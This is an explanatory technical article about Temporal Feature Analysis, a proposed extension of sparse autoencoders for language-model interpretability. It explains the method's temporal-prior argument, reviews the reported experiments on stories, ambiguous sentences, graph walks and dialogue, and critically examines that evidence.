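# Temporal Feature Analysis and the missing temporal priors of sparse autoencoders

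## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption that tokens are independent

Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) is a method for finding the concepts that a language model represents internally as it processes text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Priors in Time* as an addition to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the standard tool for this task. They criticize the SAE training objective for treating each token (a word or a piece of one) as independent of the tokens before it, although a language model's internal states depend heavily on earlier tokens. TFA splits each internal state into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

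Ekdeep Singh Lubana works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. He shares first authorship with Can Rager, an independent researcher, and Sai Sumedh Hindupur of Harvard. Most of the thirteen other authors are also at Harvard.

*Priors in Time* exists in several versions. An early one, for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, had the subtitle "A Generative View of Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Representations". It diagnosed a problem with SAEs, and its abstract ends with a call for new SAE designs. The preprint of November 2025 added TFA. The conference version (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ICLR 2026. It leaves out one of the preprint's propositions and one of its experiments, and it renames the method "Temporal SAE". The preprint's name, TFA, avoids confusion with T-SAE, a different method with nearly the same name as "Temporal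 SAE". Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) presented T-SAE at the same conference in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, which they first posted on 30 October 2025. T-SAE trains some of an SAE's outputs to stay similar across neighbouring tokens.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. A single entry seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. The hypothesis behind SAEs is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that each activation is a sum of a few such directions. A model could then represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, provided only a few are present at once.

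An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary D, a list of M directions, where M is usually much larger than the length of the activation. Given the activation xₜ at position t in the text, an encoder computes a code zₜ. The code is a list of M numbers called latents, one for each dictionary direction, and most of them are zero. Multiplying the dictionary by the code gives D zₜ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts dictionary and encoder together to minimise

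(1/T) Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ R(zₜ) ]

over T tokens. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its price. Without some pressure of this kind the encoder could use thousands of directions for every token, and no single latent would mean much.

The common SAE variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative latents to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. JumpReLU adds a fixed penalty for each nonzero latent. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each token. BatchTopK makes this selection across a whole batch of tokens, so the average is K but each token can have more or fewer. In all four, the encoder computes zₜ from xₜ alone.

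### Reading the penalty as a prior

The argument about independence depends on a Bayesian reading of this objective. Lubana and colleagues take that reading from Bruno Olshausen and David Field's work in the 1990s on sparse coding of images.

Suppose that nature first picks a code z from some distribution P(z), the prior, and then produces an activation by computing D z and adding Gaussian noise. Someone who sees only the activation x and wants the most probable code should, by Bayes' rule, minimise

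−log P(x | z) − log P(z).

With Gaussian noise, the first term is the squared reconstruction error, up to a scale factor and a constant. If the prior is proportional to exp(−λR(z)), the second term equals the penalty λR(z), up to a constant. Minimising the SAE loss therefore amounts to picking the most probable code under that prior, which the penalty implies even if nobody wrote it down. TopK and BatchTopK use a constraint instead of a penalty, but Lubana and colleagues convert the constraint into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier and obtain priors for all four variants.

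| Variant | What training imposes | Implied prior on one token's code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A cost on the summed size of the latents | Probability falls exponentially with the size of each latent |
| JumpReLU | A cost on each non-zero latent | Probability falls exponentially with the number of non-zero latents |
| TopK | Exactly K non-zero latents | Every set of K latents is equally probable |
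| BatchTopK | K non-zero latents on average | The number varies around a mean of K; sets of the same size are equally probable |

The step to independence, which is Proposition 4.1 in the paper, is short. Over a sequence of tokens the penalties add up: λR(z₁) + λR(z₂) + … + λR(z_T). The exponential of a sum is a product, so

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

If the penalty is 2 at one token and 3 at the next, the pair has prior weight e⁻⁵, which is e⁻² times e⁻³. Codes are independent when their joint probability factors in this way, with one factor per token. The function R is also the same at every position, so the codes are identically distributed and the prior is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change along the sequence. If the penalty also compared neighbours, for example through an added term ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖², the prior would not factor in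 this way, and the probability of one token's code would depend on the code before it.

The number of non-zero latents depends only on the code, so under this prior it is also independent from token to token and has the same distribution at position 5 as at position 500. Lubana and colleagues describe this as an assumption that the number of concepts needed to explain an activation stays approximately constant.

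A fixed number of active latents per token is a stronger claim than the corollary for most of the variants. TopK fixes this number, but BatchTopK fixes only its average, and independent draws with an average of K can vary widely from one token to the next. The corollary excludes a trend with position, but only from the prior. A trained BatchTopK SAE can still use more latents late in a text and fewer at the start. Strictly speaking, a hard limit on a batch's total also makes its tokens dependent, because extra latents for one token leave fewer for the others. This dependence is harder to see when a Lagrange multiplier replaces the limit with a penalty per latent.

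### Does the wrong prior make the codes wrong?

The proposition describes an objective and does not yet show that a trained SAE misses anything. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had already argued that every SAE design makes assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions shape what the SAE can detect. *Priors in Time* extends this argument to token order. There, the link between assumption and failure is weaker than it first appears, for several reasons that are inferred from the mathematics and not reported in the paper.

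A prior is only one of two terms, and good data can outweigh it. Suppose someone estimates the heights of twins from careful measurements, using an independent prior for each twin. The two estimates will still be close because the measurements are close. Likewise, an encoder will often give similar codes to two similar activations, and in practice many ordinary SAE features do persist across tokens. With TopK, the prior is flat over all sets of K latents, so the data alone determine which ones are active. But the data cannot change K, so the concern about the prior is stronger there. The preprint's second proposition describes what happens to the codes when K is too small for the local shape of the activations.

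The encoder can also pick up what earlier tokens contributed without processing those tokens, because the language model's attention layers have already copied information from earlier positions into the current activation. Lubana and colleagues illustrate their argument with a sentence that describes a dark-haired boy with a Gryffindor scarf, round glasses, a scar and a wand before it names Harry Potter. By the word "wand", the activation may well contain a direction for the Harry Potter books, and an SAE can have a latent for that direction even though it encodes one activation at a time.

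Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which data vary most. Like sparse autoencoders, it minimises a squared error summed over tokens, so the same derivation would assign it an independent prior over time. Yet Lubana and colleagues apply PCA to raw activations to display the layout of a small graph, which the model can only have inferred from the preceding few hundred tokens. An objective without a temporal term can evidently recover temporal structure, at least when that structure is prominent in single activations.

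The SAE objective has no way to break ties between codes that are equally sparse and reconstruct an activation equally well. It gives the same score to a code that continues the previous token's code and one that switches to different latents. Such ties, or near-ties, could be common in a large dictionary with many nearly parallel directions, and the codes might then change abruptly while the underlying activation changes smoothly. This is a weaker claim than that SAEs cannot represent context, but it fits Bhalla and colleagues' report that SAEs often recover only concepts that are noisy, highly local or specific to one token. They also attribute the problem to treating tokens as independent. The derivation cannot show how often these abrupt changes happen or how much they matter.

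### What the activations look like

If the activations were independent and identically distributed, the prior would be harmless. Lubana and colleagues tested whether they are on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta, using text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents.

They began with a measure of how many directions the activations occupy at a given position. Take the activations at position t from many different texts and scale each to length one. Average the matrices xxᵀ over the texts. The eigenvalues s₁, s₂, … of the resulting matrix say what share of the total lies along each principal direction, and they sum to one. The effective rank is

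1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

With three equal shares, the value is 3. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. With 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it falls to about 1.2, since nearly everything lies along one line. The authors estimate it by averaging the squared cosine similarity between activations at the same position in pairs of texts, then taking the reciprocal.

In both models the effective rank rises steadily with position. For comparison, Lubana and colleagues built a surrogate by shuffling the activations within each text, so that every position holds a random mixture from all over the text. The surrogate's effective rank stays nearly constant, as expected, because shuffling makes all positions alike. The rise in the real data is good evidence that the distribution of activations changes along the sequence. The absolute level of the effective rank is harder to interpret. For Gemma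 on web text, one appendix plots it on an axis from 90 to 120 and another on an axis from 4 to 9, probably because the two analyses prepared the activations differently.

The second measure is autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's activation and those of tokens 5 to 20 places earlier. In a stationary sequence, this similarity would depend on the distance between the two tokens but not on their position in the text. In both models, it changes noticeably with position. The surrogate for this test replaces the similarities at each distance with their average to remove the effect of position.

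The paper also measures how much of an activation the context accounts for, which neither of the previous measures does. It projects the activation at position t onto the subspace spanned by the preceding activations and calculates the fraction of the variance across texts that the projection retains. This fraction reaches about 80%. The preprint reports that figure for windows of up to 100 tokens, while the ICLR version reports it for a context of 500 tokens. The 500-token figure looks right, because the curves that the ICLR version fits for the two models give roughly 55 to 59% at position 100 and 71 to 76% at position 500.

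Five hundred random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would already capture 500/2,304, or about 22%, of the variance if the variance were the same in every direction. The ICLR version plots a random-direction baseline next to the data for this reason. The measured figure of more than 70% is much higher, but context may not explain all of the gap. An effective rank of around 100, let alone one below 10, means that most of the variance lies in a small part of the space, and 500 activations from almost any text would cover much of that part. A stricter control would project each activation onto 500 activations from an unrelated text and count only the variance that the context captures beyond that.

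"Predicted" here means that the current activation can be written as a combination of earlier ones. This is weaker than being able to forecast it from them, because the projection's weights, up to 500 of them, are fitted using the current activation itself.

Even with these caveats, the measurements leave little doubt that activations are neither independent nor identically distributed. Lubana and colleagues also infer from the rising effective rank that later activations need more concepts, but effective rank can rise without any increase in the number of concepts per activation. Suppose each activation lies along exactly one of k orthogonal directions, and each direction is equally common across texts. All k eigenvalues are then 1/k, so the effective rank is 1/(k × 1/k²) = k, yet a single latent is enough for each activation. If k grew from 10 at the start of a text to 100 further on, the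 effective rank would rise tenfold while the number of concepts per activation stayed at one.

Something like this is quite plausible for real text. Documents tend to open in similar ways and then diverge, so the activations at position 500 would vary more across documents even if no single activation had become any richer. Separating the two explanations would require counting how many latents are needed at each position to reach the same reconstruction error.

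The workshop version of *Priors in Time* comes closer to that test, reporting that SAE reconstructions get worse later in a sequence. A sparsity budget too small for late tokens would produce this, but so would a dictionary that covers common openings well and the more varied text after them badly. In the second case, the remedy would be a bigger dictionary rather than more latents per token. TFA instead reserves the sparse budget for what is new at each token and uses the preceding tokens to account for the rest.

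## Splitting an activation into a predictable and a novel part

TFA writes each activation xₜ as the sum of its predictable part and its novel part:

xₜ = xᵖₜ + xⁿₜ, where xᵖₜ = D zᵖₜ and xⁿₜ = D zⁿₜ.

The superscripts are labels, not powers. Both parts use the same dictionary D, but each has its own code. The predictive code zᵖₜ can have any number of non-zero latents, while the novel code zⁿₜ must be sparse.

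Lubana and colleagues take this division from computational neuroscience. Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, searches a changing signal for the features that change most slowly. When a dog runs across a video, the pixels change quickly but the dog remains present. According to theories of predictive coding, the brain predicts its own input and mainly processes the prediction errors. Researchers in this tradition call one part of a signal predictable, slow, invariant or dense, and the other part novel, fast, variant or sparse.

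A signal can be perfectly predictable and still change at every step, for example by alternating between two values. Whether TFA would put such a signal in the predictable part depends on how it makes its predictions.

### From activation to code

For the token at position t, the computation has four steps.

1. Encode every activation up to position t by multiplying it by the transposed dictionary and setting negative results to zero: uₜ = ReLU(Dᵀxₜ). This gives one number per dictionary direction.
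2. Compare the current encoding uₜ with the earlier ones, u₁ to uₜ₋₁, in an attention layer, which gives each earlier token a weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the vocabulary of attention, the current token is the query and the earlier tokens are the keys.
3. Average the earlier encodings with these weights. The result is the predictive code zᵖₜ. (The layer also has a learned "value" matrix, which can transform the encodings before it averages them.)
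4. Subtract the prediction D zᵖₜ from the activation and encode the remainder as an ordinary SAE would: zⁿₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − D zᵖₜ)), where σ is TopK or BatchTopK.

In a simplified example without the value matrix, the dictionary has only two directions, (1,0) and (0,1). The earlier activations are (2,0) and (4,0), and the current one is (3,1). With equal weights, the prediction is ½(2,0) + ½(4,0) = (3,0). Subtracting it from the current activation leaves (0,1), which the novel code can describe with a single latent. A TopK SAE with K = 1 would keep only the larger entry of (3,1) and reconstruct (3,0), losing the novel part, (0,1).

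Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer to minimise

(1/T) Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − D(zᵖₜ + zⁿₜ)‖² + λ R(zⁿₜ) ].

This is the SAE objective, except that the code is now a sum and the sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code. The error depends only on the sum of the two parts, so if K were 2 in the example, a prediction of (0,0) and a novel part of (3,1) would do just as well as the intended split. The limit on novel latents is therefore the only part of the objective that pushes content into the predictive code.

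### What the method still assumes

TFA keeps the independence assumption only for the novel codes. The full codes can be correlated over time, because the predictive part depends on earlier tokens. According to the preprint, even the novel codes may not really be independent, and later versions could allow some correlation between them.

As with the projection onto earlier activations, the "predictable" part depends on the current token as well as the past, because the current token is the query and so influences the attention weights. Suppose the earlier activations are again (2,0) and (4,0). If the current one is (4,1), the layer can put all its weight on the second and predict (4,0), but if it is (2,1), the layer can put all its weight on the first and predict (2,0). A forecast from the past alone would be the same in both cases. Likewise, the layer can "predict" an alternating signal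 by attending to the earlier tokens that match the current one, without having learned that the signal alternates.

The predictive code is therefore closer to a description of what the current activation shares with its context than to a forecast. Using the previous token as the query would make the code a forecast, and the drop in accuracy would measure how much the current token had contributed.

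### Training and reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and the SAEs from scratch on a billion activations from the Pile, because SAEs from other sources had given them very inconsistent results. The activations come from about halfway through each model, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero. The preprint's main text gives layer 15 for Gemma too, apparently by mistake, since its appendix and the ICLR version both give layer 12. The Llama training runs had not finished, and the authors offer those results only as an impression. The figures below are for Gemma.

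The trained models are public. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of SAEs, has a *Temporal Feature Analysis* page where visitors can enter a text and see how similar its tokens' codes are to one another. The page also lists latents for the Llama version and links to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neuronpedia announced the demo together with a code notebook and support for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a dictionary direction to its activations.

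Lubana and colleagues first compared how well each method reconstructs activations on simple stories, web text and code. They measured reconstruction error as normalised mean squared error, so lower values are better.

| Method | Error: stories | Error: web | Error: code | Variance explained: stories | Variance explained: web | Variance explained: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
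| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| TFA | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| TFA, prediction only | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

TFA does slightly better than the best SAE on stories, ties with it on web text and does slightly worse on source code, so the split does not reduce accuracy overall. These results do not show that TFA is more efficient, because it has an attention layer and a dense code that the SAEs lack. In an appendix to the ICLR version, the novel code and a BatchTopK SAE both have between about 160 and 260 non-zero latents per token on web text. TFA therefore uses its predictive code in addition to a sparse code of ordinary size.

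### What the predictive part contains

The two parts contribute very differently to the reconstruction. The ranges here cover the same three kinds of text.

| Measure | Predictive part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the norm (vector length) | 74–81% | 20–26% |
| Variance explained | 11–17% | 64–66% |
| Error if used alone | 0.49–0.57 | 3.84–4.28 |

Lubana and colleagues see this as expected under their model of activations, because a slow contextual signal dominates the average error, while variance reflects changes from token to token, which the novel code is meant to capture. They also note that a norm share of around 80% matches their earlier finding that context accounts for up to 80% of the variance. But this compares a norm with a variance, and the closer counterpart to the earlier figure is only 11–17%.

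A less interesting explanation for the large norm is that the predictive part mostly reproduces a constant. Suppose the activations alternate between (10,1) and (10,−1). A code that always outputs (10,0) has about 91% of the norm and explains none of the variance. An attention layer can easily produce such a constant, because averaging many earlier tokens cancels their differences and keeps what they share.

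The paper's numbers support this, although the following calculation is inferred from them. Subtracting the novel part from an activation leaves roughly the predictive part. The error for the novel part alone is about 4, so the predictive part has a squared length of about 4, in the error's units. By the same reasoning, the novel part has a squared length of about 0.5. The reported cosine similarity between the parts is −0.02, so they are nearly perpendicular, and the squared length of their sum is about 4.5.

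The total could be 4.5 if the unit were the variance around the mean activation. The average squared length is that variance plus the squared length of the mean, so the mean would contribute about 3.5 of the 4.5. If the unit were the squared length of the activation itself, the total would have to be near 1.

This is not conclusive. A few tokens with enormous activations could distort the averages. Also, if the error (0.139) were a fraction of the variance, it and the variance explained (0.73) should add up to 1. They don't, although averaging the variance separately over dimensions could explain the gap. Subtracting the mean activation before training and recalculating the norm shares would settle this. Either way, the predictive part is more than a constant, because a constant would explain no variance. But the 80% figure is a poor measure of how much contextual information TFA has found.

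### The predictive part on its own

The last row of the reconstruction table comes from a version that Lubana and colleagues trained without a novel code. They wanted to check whether the attention layer could reconstruct everything by itself. This version's error is more than twice that of full TFA, so the attention layer cannot, even with the current token as its query.

In the ablation, the attention layer explains 29–40% of the variance when trained alone, compared with 11–17% inside full TFA. When the two parts train together, the novel code must therefore capture some of what the attention layer could have predicted from the context. "Novel" thus means whatever the predictive code leaves over. This is also a reason to doubt that the novel codes are independent over time.

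### A dictionary that divides itself

The two codes share one dictionary but mostly use different parts of it, although the training objective does not require this division. In the Gemma model, Lubana and colleagues found that about 2,000 dictionary elements take part in the predictive code, while the other 8,000 or so are used mainly in the novel code.

The effective rank of the predictive codes is only about 20 to 30, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel codes. (The formula appears to differ from the one used in the measurements of position, so only the comparison between the codes is informative.) The 2,000 or so latents in the predictive code therefore mostly vary together in a few dozen patterns. This makes the code a compact description of context, but a person probably couldn't interpret it one latent at a time, the way SAE codes are usually read.

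In preliminary experiments, giving each code its own dictionary from the start produced nearly the same ranks and a slightly lower loss. The preprint also reports that narrowing the matrices inside the attention layer hardly affected reconstruction, which fits the low rank of the layer's output.

### Competition during training

The predictive and novel codes each explain part of the same activation, and the preprint describes how their shares change during training. At first the novel code explains most of the activation, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. As the dictionary improves, prediction becomes easier too, and after a chaotic period the predictive code explains most of the activation. The novel code's share then keeps shrinking, until its error when used alone is very high.

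In some runs, the novel code suddenly took over again after this point, leaving the predictive code useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, where switching the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK made training stable.

Such reversals are possible because the objective measures only the sum of the two parts. The preprint suggests a remedy based on the Kalman filter, a classic algorithm that predicts the state of a system and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The loss would have one term for the prediction and another for the remainder:

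‖xₜ − D zᵖₜ‖² + ‖(xₜ − D zᵖₜ) − D zⁿₜ‖².

In the earlier example, where the activation is (3,1), predicting (0,0) would make the first term 10, however well the novel code corrected the error, while predicting (3,0) would make it 1. A loss like this should also move some of the predictable variance out of the novel code, though Lubana and colleagues had not tried it.

The choice of layer also matters. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictive code did not come to dominate the norm. The preprint calls this "a feature, not a bug". Late layers have to turn context into a prediction of the next token, so the model may discard contextual information it no longer needs. If so, the prior of ordinary SAEs might be unsuitable only for early and middle layers.

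That explanation is plausible, but the training curves at layer 26 look much like those of the failed runs at layer 15, where the novel code also takes over in the end. The same instability could be the cause, rather than anything about late layers. The projection onto earlier activations could be repeated at layer 26 to test this. It needs no trained dictionary, so a sharp drop in the variance explained by context would support the paper's explanation.

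## Slow structure in stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the predictive code holds anything a reader would recognise as context, which good reconstruction alone does not show. They applied TFA and three SAEs to short stories, sentences with a misleading start, random walks on a graph, and chats between a user and an assistant. In all of these texts, something persists while the words change. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B unless stated otherwise.

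### Slow and fast parts of a text's activations

The activations for a text can be treated as a sound recording with 2,304 channels and one sample per token. A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A direction that stays active for a whole scene contributes mostly to the low frequencies, while one that appears at every comma contributes to the high ones. Lubana and colleagues split the spectrum into a slow and a fast part with equal energy (the sum of the squared values). The fastest wave that one sample per token can capture repeats every two tokens. For their stories, the cut fell at about a tenth of that wave's frequency, so the slow part consists of waves that take about 20 tokens or more to repeat.

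They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each code with the slow and fast parts of the activations. CKA tabulates the similarity of every pair of tokens in a story, once from the codes and once from one of the two parts, then scores the agreement between the tables from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
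| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TFA, novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TFA, predictive code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

TFA clearly separates slow from fast, although its objective has no frequency term. The scores are weaker evidence of what SAEs miss. The preprint concludes that SAE codes resemble only the fast part, which the ICLR version softens to "primarily". But an SAE encodes the whole activation, and half of the energy is slow by definition, so even a perfectly faithful code should resemble both parts to some degree. The same score for the raw activations would show whether 0.35 is a loss, but the paper does not report it.

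### Events in stories

The comparison used stories of up to 100 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one, a baby finds an old case full of jewels in a shop and wraps it as a present for his parents. Lubana and colleagues plotted the codes of its tokens with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The SAE codes for the seven uses of "and" were close to one another, wherever they appeared in the story. The predictive codes instead formed a smooth curve over the course of the story, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped them into stretches that roughly matched the story's events. The preprint shows similar curves for two more stories and a piece of source code.

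The paper measures smoothness by tortuosity, a metric from research on blood vessels in the brain. In its simplest form, tortuosity is the length of a path divided by the distance between its ends, so a straight line scores 1. For the story about the baby, the predictive code scored 2.8, the TopK SAE 86.9, the novel code 98.2 and the ReLU SAE 108.6. (The BatchTopK score is printed as 1069, probably 106.9 with the decimal point missing.) UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the exact ratio between these scores means little.

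The raw activations scored 76.9, so their path is almost as winding as the TopK SAE's. SAEs therefore mostly preserve a zigzag that is already in the activations. Only the predictive code is straight in this test, which weakens a comparison that Lubana and colleagues draw with "temporal straightening", an effect that neuroscientists have observed in recordings of people following stories. They suggest that the language model straightens its activations in a similar way.

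A second test used stories with labelled events. Lubana and colleagues gave GPT-5 three examples and had it write 50 stories, mostly under 150 tokens, in which the events change suddenly. In one story, two girls are looking at the stars when one of them opens her laptop, and the text turns into Python code. GPT-5 also labelled the boundaries between events, and the researchers checked that these looked sensible. They then subtracted the mean code and calculated the average cosine similarity between tokens of the same event and between tokens of different events.

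| Code | Same event | Different events |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
| TopK SAE | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| TFA, novel code | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| TFA, predictive code | 0.56 | −0.04 |

Draft tables in the ICLR version's PDF label the last row as the novel code, but the paper's text makes clear that these scores are for the predictive code.

The researchers also added random noise to the activations before encoding them. As the noise grew, the blocks in the predictive codes' similarity maps merged into larger ones, as if only the main divisions of the story remained. TFA's explained variance fell more slowly than that of the SAEs, whose explained variance dropped to about zero at some noise level.

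### What averaging alone would produce

The predictive code is a weighted average of earlier encodings, so it changes smoothly from token to token. Even if every token had a random vector unrelated to the others, the average over the previous 20 tokens would have a correlation of 0.95 with the average one token later, because the two share 19 of their 20 terms. Averaging also suppresses fast changes and keeps slow ones, and codes that do this score higher in the CKA comparison. Some of TFA's advantage could therefore come from averaging rather than from anything TFA has learned.

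The same objection applies to the test with labelled events, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. It assumes stories made of four events of 30 tokens each, with a random vector for every token, so the events have no content. The code at each token is the average of the previous 20 vectors. Two codes k tokens apart have an expected similarity of about 1 − k/20, or zero if they are more than 20 tokens apart. The average similarity is 0.50 for pairs within an event and 0.04 for pairs across events, simply because tokens in the same event tend to be closer together. Subtracting each story's mean changes these values to roughly 0.41 and −0.14. The reported values for the predictive code are 0.56 and −0.04.

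A fairer comparison would use pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart. If tokens ten places apart are much more similar when they fall within one event than when a boundary separates them, the code reflects the boundary. In the random example, both kinds of pair would score 0.5.

Averaging would also explain much of the resistance to noise. Taking the mean of 25 tokens shrinks independent noise to a fifth of its size, whereas an SAE encodes a single noisy activation at a time.

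Lubana and colleagues partly answer this with a version of TFA that has the same attention layer but was trained without a novel code. Its paths through the stories are "substantially more wound", and its clusters match the events less clearly. The architecture therefore does not force the codes to be smooth. The current token helps choose the attention weights, so the layer can jump from one earlier token to another, and it seems to do so more when it has to reconstruct the whole activation alone. In full TFA, where the novel code can handle fast changes, the layer may still simply take a broad average.

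The attention weights are better evidence that the layer has learned something. For single texts, the preprint shows that the weights form blocks, which it relates to parts of events. A plain moving average would produce a diagonal band, and its codes would drift gradually from one event to the next. Blocks with sharp edges suggest that the layer stops drawing on the old event when a new one begins. So far, this interpretation is based on inspecting a few plots.

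Neither version of the paper reports a moving average or an untrained attention layer as a baseline. The most useful baseline would be a moving average of ordinary SAE codes, because it would directly test the criticism of SAEs. If smoothing the codes over 20 tokens recovered the events, the slow information would already be in the codes, and users could extract it without training a new model. If smoothing failed while TFA succeeded, this would be much stronger evidence that SAEs lose the information.

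### "The old man the boat"

Readers of "The old man the boat" usually take "the old man" as the subject and get stuck at "the boat" because they haven't found a verb. In the correct reading, "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning to operate. Linguists call this a garden path sentence. According to the ICLR abstract, TFA can "correctly parse" such sentences.

Some of the evidence comes from clustering the tokens in a few examples. The SAE codes group "man" with "old", which fits the misleading reading, while the predictive codes group "man" with "the boat".

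For a larger test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 garden path sentences and an unambiguous control for each. Some controls have a different subject ("The sailors man the boat"), while others add a comma ("The old train, the young fight"). The researchers averaged the codes within the subject, the verb and the object, then measured how similar these averages were to each other. They reasoned that a code that reflects the ambiguity must represent all valid readings until the object appears. The similarity between verb and subject should then be about the same in both sets of sentences, and the verb should be more similar to the object than to the subject.

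The predictive code meets both expectations. Its verb-subject similarity is 0.44 in one set and 0.47 in the other, and its verb-object similarity is 0.79 and 0.85. For the TopK SAE, verb-subject similarity is 0.09 in one set and 0.38 in the other. The difference in verb-subject similarity between the two sets is about 0.4 for BatchTopK, 0.35 for the novel code and 0.2 for the ReLU SAE.

The second expectation does not separate the methods, because every code, including all three SAEs, places the verb closer to the object than to the subject in both sets of sentences. The case for TFA therefore depends on the stability of its scores. That is questionable evidence that TFA captures the ambiguity, because a code that did not represent it would be just as stable. "The old man" is ambiguous and "The sailors man" is not, so a code that represented the difference might well change between them.

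Averaging alone could again produce this pattern. If the opening marker and each token of "The old man the boat" have random vectors, and each token's code is the plain average of all the vectors before it, the expected similarity is about 0.73 between verb and subject and 0.85 between verb and object. The verb is closer to the object because later averages have more terms in common. Random vectors contain no grammatical information, so the values would be the same for "The sailors man the boat".

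Gemma processes text from left to right, and TFA uses only the current and earlier tokens, so TFA and SAEs each give "man" the same code in "The old man the boat" and "The old man left the boat", although "man" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Only the codes of later words can reflect the correct reading. The published results are compatible with a correct parse but do not establish one. A direct test would train a simple classifier on the later codes to predict whether "man" was a verb or a noun, then compare its accuracy for TFA and SAEs.

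### A map learned from a random walk

In stories and ordinary sentences, the model can draw on what it learned in training. The preprint also tests it on a task where it cannot, which Core Francisco Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. The task places random words such as "apple", "car" and "house" on a three-by-three grid. A random walk moves between neighbouring nodes for 500 tokens, and the model sees only the resulting list of words. After seeing enough of the list, it begins to predict words next to the last one on the grid.

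This grid is the small graph that PCA reveals in the raw activations. Lubana and colleagues repeated the PCA with the codes and found that the predictive codes show the grid clearly, while the SAE codes and the novel codes show only part of it. This result also needs a baseline, because even averages of random word vectors should reproduce something like the grid. The most recent words in a random walk are mostly close to the current one on the grid, so averages taken at neighbouring nodes have many words in common.

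The next experiment is more informative because it tests whether the model uses what the code describes. The researchers took the last token of a walk, replaced its position in the PCA map with that of another node, and checked whether the model then predicted that node's neighbours. Editing the predictive code had the expected effect for 4 of the 9 nodes, while editing SAE codes had essentially none. According to the main text, no other code allowed such edits, but an appendix reports that 2 of the 4 nodes also responded to edits of the novel code.

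This is the only test in which Lubana and colleagues change a code and observe the model's behaviour. TFA does better than the SAEs, and smoothness alone would not guarantee that result. But the edits failed for most nodes, the test used only one small artificial task, and the ICLR version leaves the experiment out.

The preprint repeats the plot of the grid and several of the story tests with Llama-3.1-8B and finds similar patterns. Training had not finished, so these results add little evidence. Both models are small, and it is unknown whether the same division appears in much larger ones.

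### User and assistant in dialogue

For dialogue, Lubana and colleagues used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from the chat dataset Ultrachat. They took activations from Gemma-2-2B-IT, a version of the model that Google trained further to follow instructions. TFA and the SAEs were trained only on activations from the original model, so the test also shows how well they transfer to the instruction-trained version.

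In a UMAP plot of many conversations, the predictive codes separate the user's tokens from the assistant's, and within each group they run smoothly from early to late positions. The SAE codes and the novel codes form diffuse clouds in which the roles are harder to tell apart. The tortuosity of a single conversation is 2.0 for the predictive code, 30.0 for the novel code and between 26.5 and 32.2 for the SAEs. As with the stories, the raw activations, at 24.8, are almost as winding as the SAE codes.

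The transfer to a different model is encouraging, but role and position are hard to separate in these data. Most of the conversations contain just one exchange within the first 350 tokens, with the user's tokens first and the assistant's after, so a code that only tracked position would separate the roles fairly well. Longer conversations with many changes of speaker would allow a comparison of user and assistant tokens at the same positions. They would also show how quickly the predictive code changes when the speaker does, which matters for using it to follow a conversation.

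### Are the novel codes still readable?

People usually interpret an SAE latent with a feature card, which lists the passages where the latent is most active and the words that its dictionary direction makes more or less likely as the next token. If feature cards did not work for TFA's novel latents, the method would gain context but lose the interpretability that SAEs already provide.

Lubana and colleagues used the standard procedure to make cards for the novel latents. They show examples for optimism, manipulation, university and slang next to cards from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma. All four novel latents respond to relevant words and passages, and their cards look about as readable as those for the SAEs.

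However, four examples give little evidence about the typical latent, since about 8,000 dictionary elements are used mainly for the novel code. The comparison is purely qualitative, and automated scores appeared only in later work. Lubana and colleagues also did not systematically test whether changing a novel latent changes the model's output in the way its card suggests.

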